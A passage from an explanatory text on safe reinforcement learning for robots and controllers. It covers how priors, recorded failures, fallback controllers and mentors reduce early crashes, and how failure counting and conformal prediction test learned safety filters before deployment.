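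The counts exclude the method's initial data, which were 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, the latter as many as the method collects in 100 of its later training rounds. A stabilizing controller produced these data without any safety constraint, with random noise added to its actions and every second action replaced by a random one. The comparison is fair in the sense that the competing methods received the same data or the same number of uncounted interactions. But someone who wanted to train a physical walker this way would first have to let it take two million random actions, or find a log from a similar machine.

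On the cart task, the initial data were far from the goal, so the trusted region had to grow a long way before the cart could reach it. The walker learned a gait that was absent from its initial data, but its performance then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is poor at expanding the trusted region when there are many dimensions.

They also checked whether low disagreement meant high accuracy. For the models from the first five rounds of one cart run, they compared predictions with the true next state on two grids of 6,561 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every prediction inside the trusted region had an error below 0.01, and the models were also accurate well beyond it. This is direct evidence for the most important step, inferring accuracy from low disagreement, but it covers only single-step predictions on two flat slices of a four-dimensional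 space.

The method does not rule out all seven networks agreeing on a wrong prediction. Networks trained on the same flights at heights 1 and 2 could all predict that high thrust works at height 3, and the ship with the faulty engine would crash while its filter measured no uncertainty. Assuming a bound like B excludes this case, if B is correct. Eisele and colleagues instead state that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the trusted region, and they check that accuracy by experiment. Their failure counts are therefore strong evidence about two simulated machines with plenty of initial data, but they set no limit on how often another machine would fail.

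## Using prior knowledge to reduce early failures

Dyna-SAuR's low failure counts leave out up to four million earlier interactions. That experience is a form of prior knowledge, meaning anything the learner has before its first counted trial. Other forms include a guess about which actions are safe, a clumsy controller that doesn't crash, and a person who can answer questions. Errors in any of these can lead the learner to take fatal actions and crash. They can also rule out viable actions, and the learner may never discover such an error because it avoids those actions.

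### The starting guess of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process needs a prior mean and a covariance, both guessed before the first sample. The prior mean is the score it gives each untried pair. The covariance sets how far scores may differ from that mean and how closely the scores of different pairs are related.

Heim and colleagues treat the probability that a state-action pair's safety measure is below zero as the probability that the pair is unviable, so the prior mean determines which pairs the learner may try first. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.2, the learner might count a pair as viable when its probability of being viable is above 60%, but try it only when that probability is above 80%.

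| Prior mean of an untried pair | Probability that it is viable | Counts as viable | Learner may try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No | No |
| 0.1 | 69% | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 93% | Yes | Yes |

The learner tries the pair with a mean of 0.3 without any evidence, even if that pair is actually fatal. It starts by treating the pair with a mean of 0 as unviable, and if that is wrong, only good results from similar pairs can correct it.

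The length scale determines how much one result changes the estimated scores of similar pairs. Suppose every pair starts with a mean of 0, and the learner then measures a score of 0.4 for one of them. With a common covariance formula and a length scale of 0.1, the probability that a pair 0.2 units away is viable rises to 61%, which is too low for the learner to try it. With a length scale of 0.3, the probability rises to 97% and the learner tries it. If the length scale is too long, the learner therefore overestimates the scores of pairs near a success and underestimates those near a crash.

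Heim and colleagues chose both guesses carefully in their experiment with a simulated runner on a springy leg. The state was a single number, the share of the runner's energy that was potential at the top of each flight. To set the covariance, they simulated a runner whose spring was 20% too soft, with a stiffness of 6,560 newtons per metre instead of 8,200. They argue this is reasonable because the covariance describes only general features, such as how quickly the scores change, which an inaccurate simulation can still approximate.

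They centred the prior mean on a gait that they already knew would repeat from stride to stride. They did not take it from the simulation because the mean is usually more sensitive to such errors. They recommend starting from a motion that is stable, or at least drifts away slowly, so that the learner can collect samples close to it before moving on.

This prior was very cautious, yet after 500 samples the estimate covered nearly all of the viable set. The convergence theorem requires an optimistic start, so it didn't guarantee this result. The estimate could grow because each successful stride also raised the scores of similar strides. The failures, 8% of the samples, clustered along the one edge where similar strides can have very different scores.

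Heim and colleagues did not run the same experiment without the prior, so nobody knows how many failures it prevented. The runner and the spaceship both failed in 8% of their samples, even though the spaceship started with a deliberately poor prior mean. The matching rates don't show that the runner's prior was useless, because the two systems and their settings differed. The simulated error was also mild. A spring that is too soft changes one number in otherwise correct equations, whereas a real foot may slip in ways the simulation leaves out. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even a reasonable prior gives no hard guarantee against failure.

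### Failures collected beforehand

A learner can also start with a safety critic trained on earlier failures. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one on an easy task in a setting where failures were acceptable, then used it to restrict the agent on a harder task. Their method, SQRL, removes any proposed action whose discounted failure probability exceeds a threshold. If every proposed action exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest discounted failure probability.

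In simulated tests of SQRL, a four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then had to reach 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell in around 5% of episodes with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. These rates exclude pretraining, which took 500,000 steps for the walking robot.

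The critic detected only falls that were a few steps away. With the walking robot's discount factor of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a fall that is certain to happen but is seven or more steps away scores at most 0.08 and passes the check. This is acceptable only if the robot can still recover six steps before a fall.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses on the new task keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its training data cover every state and action the agent meets on the new task. The researchers say these assumptions apply only to their analysis, not to their experiments. A robot that walks faster will probably reach states it never saw at the lower speed, and a critic that wrongly scores those states as safe would let it fall.

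A critic can also overestimate risk. When a robotic hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pretraining, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method but performed worse than the unrestricted agent. Srinivasan and colleagues note that if the training data include a poor early policy, the critic can rate a careful action as dangerous because that policy failed soon afterwards. They therefore trained the critic mainly on data from policies that it restricted.

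A higher threshold lets the agent take more risk. In the lava task, the agent took the long way around with a threshold of 0.05 and went between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. A user can also deliberately make the critic overestimate the chance of failure, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did. Their method can start from recorded data too.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collected failures deliberately. For most tasks, they steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points. They used the resulting data to train a safety critic and a separate recovery policy, which takes over when the critic rates a proposed action as too risky. The main policy pursues only the task.

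The table shows how many violations the records contained and how often the recovery policy was already in control when the agent later violated a constraint during training.

| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Later violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 86% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27% |
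| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58% |
| Physical robot arm seen through a camera | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In the block task, the critic gave a warning before nearly every violation, but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that these figures also count late warnings as recovery failures. By the time of a late warning, the state may already have been unviable, and then no recovery policy could have helped. On the physical arm, the critic gave no warning before any of the collisions, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented them.

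In the block task, the method did much worse without pretraining. Keeping the pretraining but switching off later updates did much less harm. The method still performed well with only 1,000 recorded transitions, which would include only about 18 violations if they were as common as in the full record.

The method of Thananjeyan and colleagues had a ratio of task successes to violations 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method in simulation, and about three times as high on the physical arm. This ratio leaves out the violations in the records collected before training, which numbered 649 on the physical arm. Most competing methods started with the same records, so the comparison is mostly fair, but the total number of violations was much higher than the number counted during training. The advantage of collecting violations beforehand is that a person can supervise them and choose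 when they happen.

### Keeping a prior during further training

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to robots that already know their task and need to improve. They trained a robot arm on recorded demonstrations of success, failure and recovery, then let it practise three tasks, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. Before each action, a learned model predicts the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high.

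On the physical arm, this reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1% on average and raised task performance by 11.3%. The reduction in failures is large, but more than a quarter of them remained. The method is also not model-free, because it predicts future states.

Li and colleagues explain the higher performance with a theorem. Its main assumption is that the recovery policy finds a safe action with high probability in any state. This is false by definition in an unviable state, so in their setting the assumption is plausible only if the alarm comes early enough, as with the block task.

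The predictive model and the recovery policy both stayed frozen during practice because there were few failures to learn from. Freezing protects what the robot learned from its demonstrations, but it also preserves any mistakes. If the arm encounters a heavier object that slides further, the frozen model will keep underestimating the danger.

Without such protection, further training can erase a prior. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) warns that simply continuing to train a policy on a real robot after training it in simulation can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities. A walking policy that never fell in simulation could therefore start falling because of the further training, even if the original policy would have stayed upright on the real floor.

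Some pretrained parts need to keep learning during adaptation. *SLowRL* (2026) describes a method for adapting walking and jumping robots from simulation to the real world that combines safety constraints with low-rank updates, which can change a network's weights only in a small number of directions. The robot had no failures during training, while ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights led to frequent falls. But training failed to converge when the researchers froze the critic that estimates task rewards, because its estimates were still based on the simulator. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who froze the parts that predict and prevent failure and let the task policy keep learning.

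### A safe but poor controller

Engineers often have a controller that is safe but slow or wasteful. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a controller as a fallback while a better one learns. Their method, SOOPER, keeps the expected total cost of an episode below a limit d, with later costs discounted by γ per step. Before each action, it computes

cost so far + γᵗ × Q,

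where t is the number of steps taken. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes the proposed action and the fallback controls everything after that. If the total is below d, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the fallback acts.

Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4, and γ is 0.99. After 50 steps, γᵗ is about 0.61. If Q is 8, the total, 4 + γᵗQ, is 8.8 and the learner may proceed. If Q is 12, the total is 11.3 and the fallback takes over. The rule works because the learner takes an action only if the fallback could then finish the episode within the limit.

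The choice of fallback determines which actions the learner can explore. Suppose the learner has an accurate model of the four-height spaceship and accepts no crashes. If the fallback always uses high thrust, it can keep the ship alive from heights 1, 2 and 3, so the rule permits all seven viable pairs. If the fallback always uses low thrust, it crashes from height 3, so the rule forbids switching the engine off at height 2 and hovering at height 3, which leaves five pairs. Both fallbacks are safe for a ship that starts at height 1, but the second keeps the learner away from height 3, even though that height is viable.

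SOOPER fits a model of the unknown dynamics and estimates the model's uncertainty. It adds a penalty proportional to this uncertainty when it computes Q. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every training episode's policy then meets the cost limit. The proof requires a fallback that is safe under every model the user considers plausible at the start. It also requires known slope limits and a norm bound, like those ActSafe requires. As with ActSafe, a single run can still exceed the limit.

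The penalty in the theorem is severe. For a system with four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step, γ of 0.99 and a confidence factor of 2, the formula multiplies the uncertainty by 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 in the next state therefore adds about 6 to the cost of one step. A learner using this penalty would use its fallback almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate.

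A learner that always used its fallback would never improve. SOOPER therefore trains its policy on simulated steps and ends a simulated episode whenever the rule would switch to the fallback. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid switching whenever it can safely earn more reward itself. It also receives a bonus reward for visiting uncertain states.

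Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost during training, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe's guarantee covers only its final policy, so its performance during training could be arbitrarily poor.

In tests on five simulated tasks, with fallbacks trained under the wrong dynamics, SOOPER kept its cost within the limit throughout training on every task. It performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. All the methods started from the same prior policy, so the results compare how well they use a prior but don't measure how much the prior itself helps.

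They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the fallback's reward and kept its average cost within the limit. This is unusually strong evidence for a method of this kind, because the learning took place on hardware and the simulator was imperfect.

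If the fallback is less safe than the user believes, the learner may hand over control in a state where the fallback crashes. For example, the fallback for the spaceship whose engine stalls at high thrust near the ground would work at heights 1 and 2 but destroy the ship at height 3. A test from the usual starting state would not reveal this, because the fallback never goes to height 3 by itself.

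### Finding a way back in a simulator

If there is no fallback, a simulator can sometimes find one. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, assume that a failed system can never recover, so if a robot can return from a new state to a known safe state, the new state can't be a failure.

Their filter simulates each proposed action, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads back to within a distance δ of the current state. If it finds one, the robot may take the action. Otherwise the filter rejects the action and requests another, and after a fixed number of rejections it ends the episode. This test doesn't require the user to define failure.

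Like other methods that require a way back, this filter would never let the spaceship go to height 3, although that height is viable.

The search itself can also cause the filter to reject safe actions. Pflueger and Everett simulated 300,000 short trajectories of a robot moving at random among 15 obstacles and compared the filter's decisions with the true answers. The filter rejected a safe action 264,064 times at the stricter setting, δ = 0.075, and 27,974 times at δ = 0.15. It never accepted an unsafe one. If each trajectory ran for its full ten steps, the error rates were about 9% and 1% of actions.

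Loosening the setting did no harm in this test, but Pflueger and Everett warn that it makes false approvals more likely. A state close to a safe one may itself be unsafe, especially near the edge of the viability kernel. The method also relies on the simulator being correct. If the simulator overestimates the strength of a ship's engine, the method could find a way back up from height 3 that doesn't exist.

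### Asking a mentor

A person who knows the machine can tell the learner what to do at height 3 before it has crashed there. This avoids the problem of the two ships with identical records if the person knows which ship it is. But a person can't answer questions at every step forever, so the practical question is whether the learner can gradually do without this help.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general it can't. In each of T rounds of their model, an agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the right one. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of surviving all the rounds is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The agent never observes these probabilities.

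They assume that advice carries over between similar inputs. If the agent uses the mentor's action for a different input at distance D, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round is within L × D of its chance with the right action, for some constant L. Despite this assumption, they prove that if an agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows, even if the mentor would never cause a catastrophe.

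The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each wrong action then has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the agent asks only 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. As T grows, a worst-case problem can always have many more sections than the agent has questions.

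Requests can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough. One suitable measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the family's policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, policies that each use high thrust below some threshold height and low thrust above it form a family with a VC dimension of 1, because none of them uses low thrust at one height and high thrust at a greater height. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are sufficiently random. If an adversary chooses the inputs, Plaut and colleagues require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

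Their algorithm combines two reasons for asking:

- It asks at random in a small share of rounds and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor. This limits how often the agent makes a mistake.
- It also asks when the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. This limits how harmful a mistake can be.

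Under these conditions, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds with a question approach zero. Progress is slow when inputs have many dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the share of rounds with a question takes 64 times as many rounds with one input dimension, and about 262,000 times as many with four.

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is reckless. It can also fail if advice doesn't carry over between similar inputs. For example, low thrust may be harmless just above the lowest height from which a ship can recover, but it is fatal slightly lower down. An agent will crash there if it applies advice to inputs that differ too much from the one the advice was given for. If it applies advice too narrowly, it will keep asking the mentor questions it could answer itself.

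The model also compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, even if the agent's own actions led to them. It therefore doesn't penalize the agent for reaching a state it can't recover from, which is an important part of the spaceship's problem. If the agent drifts down to height 4, even the mentor can't prevent a crash, so the agent matches the mentor's performance and still crashes. Plaut and colleagues list systems with irreversible actions and only one attempt as an open problem.

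A mentor's answer also gives little information about the other actions in a state. The mentor tells the ship to use high thrust at height 3, but that doesn't establish whether low thrust there is fatal. A mentor can therefore help a learner act safely without giving it enough to calculate the safety measure.

### Choosing a prior

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Decide where failures are affordable.** Count the failures needed to collect data or train a fallback as well as those during later learning. If a collision at low speed costs almost nothing, it may be worth causing some deliberately, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did.
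2. **Look for a controller that already works.** Test it in the states where it would have to take over, starting with the easiest. If it works only near one operating point, centre a cautious prior mean there instead of relying on it everywhere.
3. **Check what the recorded data cover.** The data need failures close to the states the new task will visit. A record of successes alone can only show where to start.
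4. **Use a simulator for the features it is likely to get right.** Change its uncertain constants by 20% in both directions and see which results stay the same. If the length scales vary, start with the shortest, because it extends each success over the smallest distance.
5. **Add a mentor where the other sources are silent.** Have the learner ask in unfamiliar states, and make sure that the mentor can answer before the state becomes unviable.
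6. **Measure what the prior contributes.** Run the learner in simulation with and without it, and record both the number of failures and how much of the viable set the learner finds. A prior that halves the failures by confining the learner to half the viable set may not be an improvement.
7. **Watch for both kinds of error on the real machine.** A crash after an approved action suggests that the prior is too hopeful, and the user should tighten it before continuing. If there are no crashes but the fallback keeps taking over just as often, the prior may be too fearful. The user can then relax it first in the places where a failure would cost least.

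## Testing a safety function before it has converged

Even with a good prior, someone has to decide when an unfinished estimate is reliable enough to overrule a controller on a real machine. That decision should depend on how often the machine would fail with the current estimate as its safety filter, which an engineer can measure without knowing how the estimate works. Convergence is the wrong standard because it is often impossible to tell whether a model-free learner has converged.

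### Counting failures

The simplest test is to run the filtered machine many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of 300 independent runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher rate makes this probability lower. After 300 clean runs, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

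The test can also allow for some failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N states at random from the set that a filter rates safe, run the controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. The failure rate is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k.

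The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the rate were exactly ε. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, a test that allows no failures needs 299 runs, one that allows a single failure needs 473, and one that allows two needs 628. The engineer has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

"Independent" means that each run starts from a freshly drawn state and no run affects another. Three hundred consecutive steps of one flight count as a single trial. In a deterministic system, repeating a run from the same state produces the same result, so it adds no information.

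The tests must also use the same machine, filter, threshold, nominal policy and distribution of starting states as in actual use. The test runs must be just as long too, because a ten-second test would miss a crash that takes a minute to develop.

Even then, the result is an average over starting states. Suppose the four-height spaceship starts at height 3 in one run out of 200, and its filter approves the fatal low thrust there, so every run from that height ends in a crash. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, so "below 1%" is correct, and 300 runs will all finish without a crash 22% of the time. If particular states matter, the engineer should test them separately. Here, a single run from height 3 would be enough to expose the fault.

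Failures during a test on hardware are real crashes. A filter that fails in 5% of runs would crash about 15 times in 300 runs. An engineer who requires a test with no crashes can stop at the first one, which would come after 20 runs on average.

### Measuring how optimistic the estimate is

Counting shows whether a filter is good enough but not how to correct it. Conformal prediction can help correct it by using a predictor's past errors to bound its next error.

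Suppose an engineer has measured a safety function's errors on 19 cases it did not train on. If a twentieth case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the twenty, so the largest of the first 19 errors is a limit that the new error exceeds at most 5% of the time. For n measured errors and an accepted probability α of exceeding the limit, the limit is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method requires only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one source satisfy this.

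In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) apply the idea to a learned worst future margin. They sample a state, record its predicted value, and run the learned backup controller from there to find the value it actually achieves. The error is the amount by which the prediction was too high. They count underestimates as zero because those don't cause failures.

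The table shows a made-up case with nine states of a car, with margins in metres and no discounting.

| State | Predicted margin | Margin in the run | Overestimate | Approved after subtracting 0.4 | Approved after subtracting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
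| F | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| G | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| H | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| I | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | No | No |

For a miss rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest overestimate is 0.4. The filter subtracts 0.4 from every prediction and approves a state only if the result is positive. It still approves H, from which the car crashed. For a miss rate of 10%, k is 9, so the filter subtracts the largest overestimate, 0.6. It then rejects H, but also G and I, which were safe. For a miss rate of 5%, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the engineer would need at least ten more states.

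The nominal miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With nine states and a nominal rate of 20%, the true rate has a one-in-ten chance of being above 37%. With the 10,000 states that Tabbara and colleagues used, the true rate will usually be within half a percentage point of the nominal one.

A user also needs to know which error rate a method limits. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 proposed actions, 100 of them unsafe, and approves 700, including 5 unsafe ones.

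| Error rate | In this example | Limited by the method of |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals among all proposals | 0.5% | Tabbara and colleagues |
| Unsafe actions among approvals | 0.7% | Lin and Bansal |
| Approvals among unsafe actions | 5% | Mootz and colleagues |
| Refusals among safe actions | 23% | None of them |

The third method, from *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), calibrates only on unsafe actions. A limit of 5% then requires at least 19 actions after which the backup controller failed to recover, which could mean 19 crashes on a physical machine.

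### What a correction costs

Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction of this kind reduces to their counting method, so both use the same evidence and face the same trade-off between wrong approvals and wrong refusals. In their simulation of three cars avoiding one another, a few bad predictions had caused most of the correction, so tolerating a few failures in the sample enlarged the certified set by about 45%, while lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%.

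In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) corrected a learned safety value for a similar three-car problem after three million simulated runs. With their most aggressive setting, 2.2% of test runs before the correction started in a state rated safe and then failed. After the correction none did, but the share of runs that started in a state wrongly rated unsafe rose from zero to 16%.

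If the estimate is poor enough, no states can be certified as safe after the correction. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) allowed at most 0.1% of certified states to be unsafe. For a drone that only moves up and down, two of the training methods they compared certified no states. Their own method certified 24.6% of all states, compared with the 26.2% that were truly safe.

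They also used their corrected value to filter the controller of a simulated race car. The unfiltered controller crashed in all 30 runs, after 36 metres on average, and the filtered one completed all 30 without a collision. However, 30 runs without a collision are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

These three groups trained with known equations of motion. The tests work equally well for a model-free estimate if someone can start the machine in the sampled states.

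A stricter threshold can cause failures. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters from different random starting weights for a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming the other way. Over 50 runs each, the filters had violation rates of 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%, compared with 46% for the nominal controller alone. The second filter, the worst of the five, also had the largest correction. The researchers think it handed control to its backup too early, in states unlike those where the backup had trained. Its violation rate was still less than half that of the nominal controller alone.

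An ensemble then combined all five filters. The nominal controller keeps control if at least one filter approves its action after applying that filter's own correction. Otherwise, the backup of the filter with the highest corrected value takes over. The ensemble had violations in 2 of 50 runs (4%), compared with an average of 8% for its members, but the best member had a lower rate. This small sample is compatible with a true rate of up to 12% for the ensemble. Combining filters is useful when nobody knows beforehand which one is good. Calibration reduces the influence of unreliable filters by giving them larger corrections, but one mistaken approval is still enough to let an action through.

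The corrections change which states the car visits, so Tabbara and colleagues finish by testing the whole switched system on new runs. If none of these runs fails, their formula for this second stage gives the same result as the counting rule.

### Adjusting the filter while it runs

A fixed correction can become wrong if the machine meets new conditions. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust it at every step. Their method, ACoFi, compares each predicted safety value with a target it can compute one step later. It records an error if the prediction was too high by more than the current correction. It then updates its tolerance a, where a lower tolerance means a larger correction:

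new a = a + λ(α − error).

The error is 1 or 0, α is the target error rate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. In the first experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so an error lowered the tolerance by 0.04 and a correct step raised it by 0.01. Four correct steps offset one error, which keeps the long-run share of errors near one in five.

The guarantee covers the long-run share of errors, not any particular step. If the tolerance starts at 0.2, the share after T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. That allows up to 27 errors in the first 50 steps and up to 217 in the first 1,000. These errors can be consecutive, for example while the car passes an obstacle.

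ACoFi measures error by checking the network's value for one state against a target based partly on the same network's value for the next state, rather than by counting crashes. It can therefore miss a mistake that affects both values. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and do not claim that the backup is safe.

In tests on a simulated car with random disturbances to its speed and steering, ACoFi reduced the number of steps with a learned value below the safety threshold from 3.4 per run with a fixed threshold to 2.4, out of roughly 600. In a harder navigation task with camera images, ACoFi's strictest setting reduced the number of steps with an unsafe value from 140 per 1,000 to 20. The car reached 0.8 goals per run at that setting, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a filter. The results support adaptive thresholds, but the tests measure safety largely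 by the learned value, which may be wrong.

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) runs new tests during operation. In its simulation, a drone has to overtake an opponent and fly through a gate before it. A coarse test before the race certifies a region where the learned controller should succeed. If the drone is outside that region, the method draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates 158 random starts inside the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude the closest failure and tests again with new samples.

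The drone has four modes. The learned controller flies the drone in the region certified beforehand and in any ball that passes the local test. Elsewhere, a planning controller steers it toward the nearest certified region. The planner also takes over once the drone has overtaken its opponent and lined up with the gate. Across 500 starting states, this combination succeeded more often than the learned controller alone, the planner alone or the other methods tested.

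Smith and colleagues certify a failure rate of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. For a ball whose size was fixed before the last batch, the counting rule would give a stronger limit of 4.3%. But the method can try several times until a batch is clean, and the researchers leave a guarantee for the full procedure to future work. Both limits apply to random starts in the ball, and the states the drone visits in a race may be riskier. The checks also need a simulator and a fast computer. On the researchers' workstation, each decision took 126 milliseconds on average, but the drone needed one every 100 milliseconds.

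### Testing predictions from a learned model

A learner without a simulator can fit a model and calibrate that. In Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, a network predicts the state at each of the next K steps. The researchers compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories and use conformal prediction to put a margin around each predicted state. A start passes if none of the resulting regions contains an unsafe state. They check 2,000 new starts, and with their settings the certified probability of staying safe for K steps is

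(share of starts that pass − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95.

The 0.03 allows for the limited number of starts, the 0.9 for trajectories that leave the predicted regions, and the 0.95 for the confidence level. Even if every start passes, the result is only 83%.

Ma and colleagues also train the policy to make these regions small and safe. In a pole-balancing task, their policy kept a high certified probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, whereas none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On two drone tasks, two competing methods had guarantees of similar length, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay almost still. A good safety result should therefore come with a measure of task performance.

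The theorem assumes that the margins are reliable for every individual start, but standard conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starts. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 would avoid the assumption and lower the best possible result only from 82.9% to 82.6%.

Counting failures directly would give a much stronger result. If all 1,000 calibration trajectories used the final policy and none failed, the failure rate over the same K steps would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The predicted regions are mainly useful because they show when and where a failure might occur, which gives the learner something to improve.

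### What random samples miss

All these methods limit the probability of failure, and a region can have a tiny probability but still contain a crash. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many samples it takes to map every place that a system can reach to within a distance r. They prove that in the worst case the number grows in proportion to

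(e^(LT) / r)ⁿ,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run, and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories separate.

Suppose the starting set has the same volume as a ball of radius 1, L and T are both 1, and the map must be accurate to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula shows that with four state variables, no method can achieve this for every such system with fewer than about 39,000 random samples. With eight variables, the minimum is 1.3 billion. Doubling the length of the run multiplies the four-variable minimum by 55.

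The 300-run test doesn't depend on the number of variables because it only estimates how often the machine fails under the tested conditions. It doesn't find every way the machine can fail, and a new policy or an adversary might make a rare failure common.

Choosing samples deliberately helps somewhat. On a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that searches for extreme outcomes. According to their fitted trends, halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. With the targeted method, the factors were about 7 and 23. The theorem covers only random samples from a system with a fixed controller, so it doesn't rule out targeted methods that do better. Engineers can also use structure they already know, for example by testing separately near the edge of the allowed set.

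### When a test expires

A test result applies only to the estimate, threshold, nominal policy and environment that were tested. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states that its conformal guarantee requires the calibration runs and the later run to come from the same closed-loop process, meaning the same system under the same control.

Learning constantly breaks this condition. Mootz and colleagues require the safety score to be fixed before calibration, because a network trained on the calibration data will make smaller errors there than elsewhere. A new task policy can move the critical set, so that a previously harmless error becomes fatal even if the estimate hasn't changed. An update that only makes the filter stricter also needs a new test, since the backup may take over in states it was never trained in.

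A small change in the environment can raise the failure rate well above the limit established by testing. Suppose a filter fails in at most 1% of runs under the tested conditions, but 2% of its later runs begin in conditions that the tests never included, such as a wet floor. If the machine always fails in those conditions, the overall failure rate could be almost 3%.

Running 300 trials after every update is impractical. An engineer can instead freeze a copy of the filter and the task policy, test them together, and use them while a second copy learns. The second copy replaces the first only after passing its own test. It can train on the runs that tested the first copy, but its own test needs new runs.

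Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version passes by luck. If a learner produces 20 versions that each fail in 1% of runs, and each gets 300 trials, there is a 63% chance that at least one never fails in its trials. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 trials per version. Unlike a bound proved for the learner itself, these tests don't cover failures that happen while the second copy explores.

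### Warning signs

Between tests, the filter's own record can show that something is wrong.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure soon after an approval | The network extrapolated to an action missing from its data, or the machine has changed | Whether similar transitions are in the record, and whether familiar actions still have the same results |
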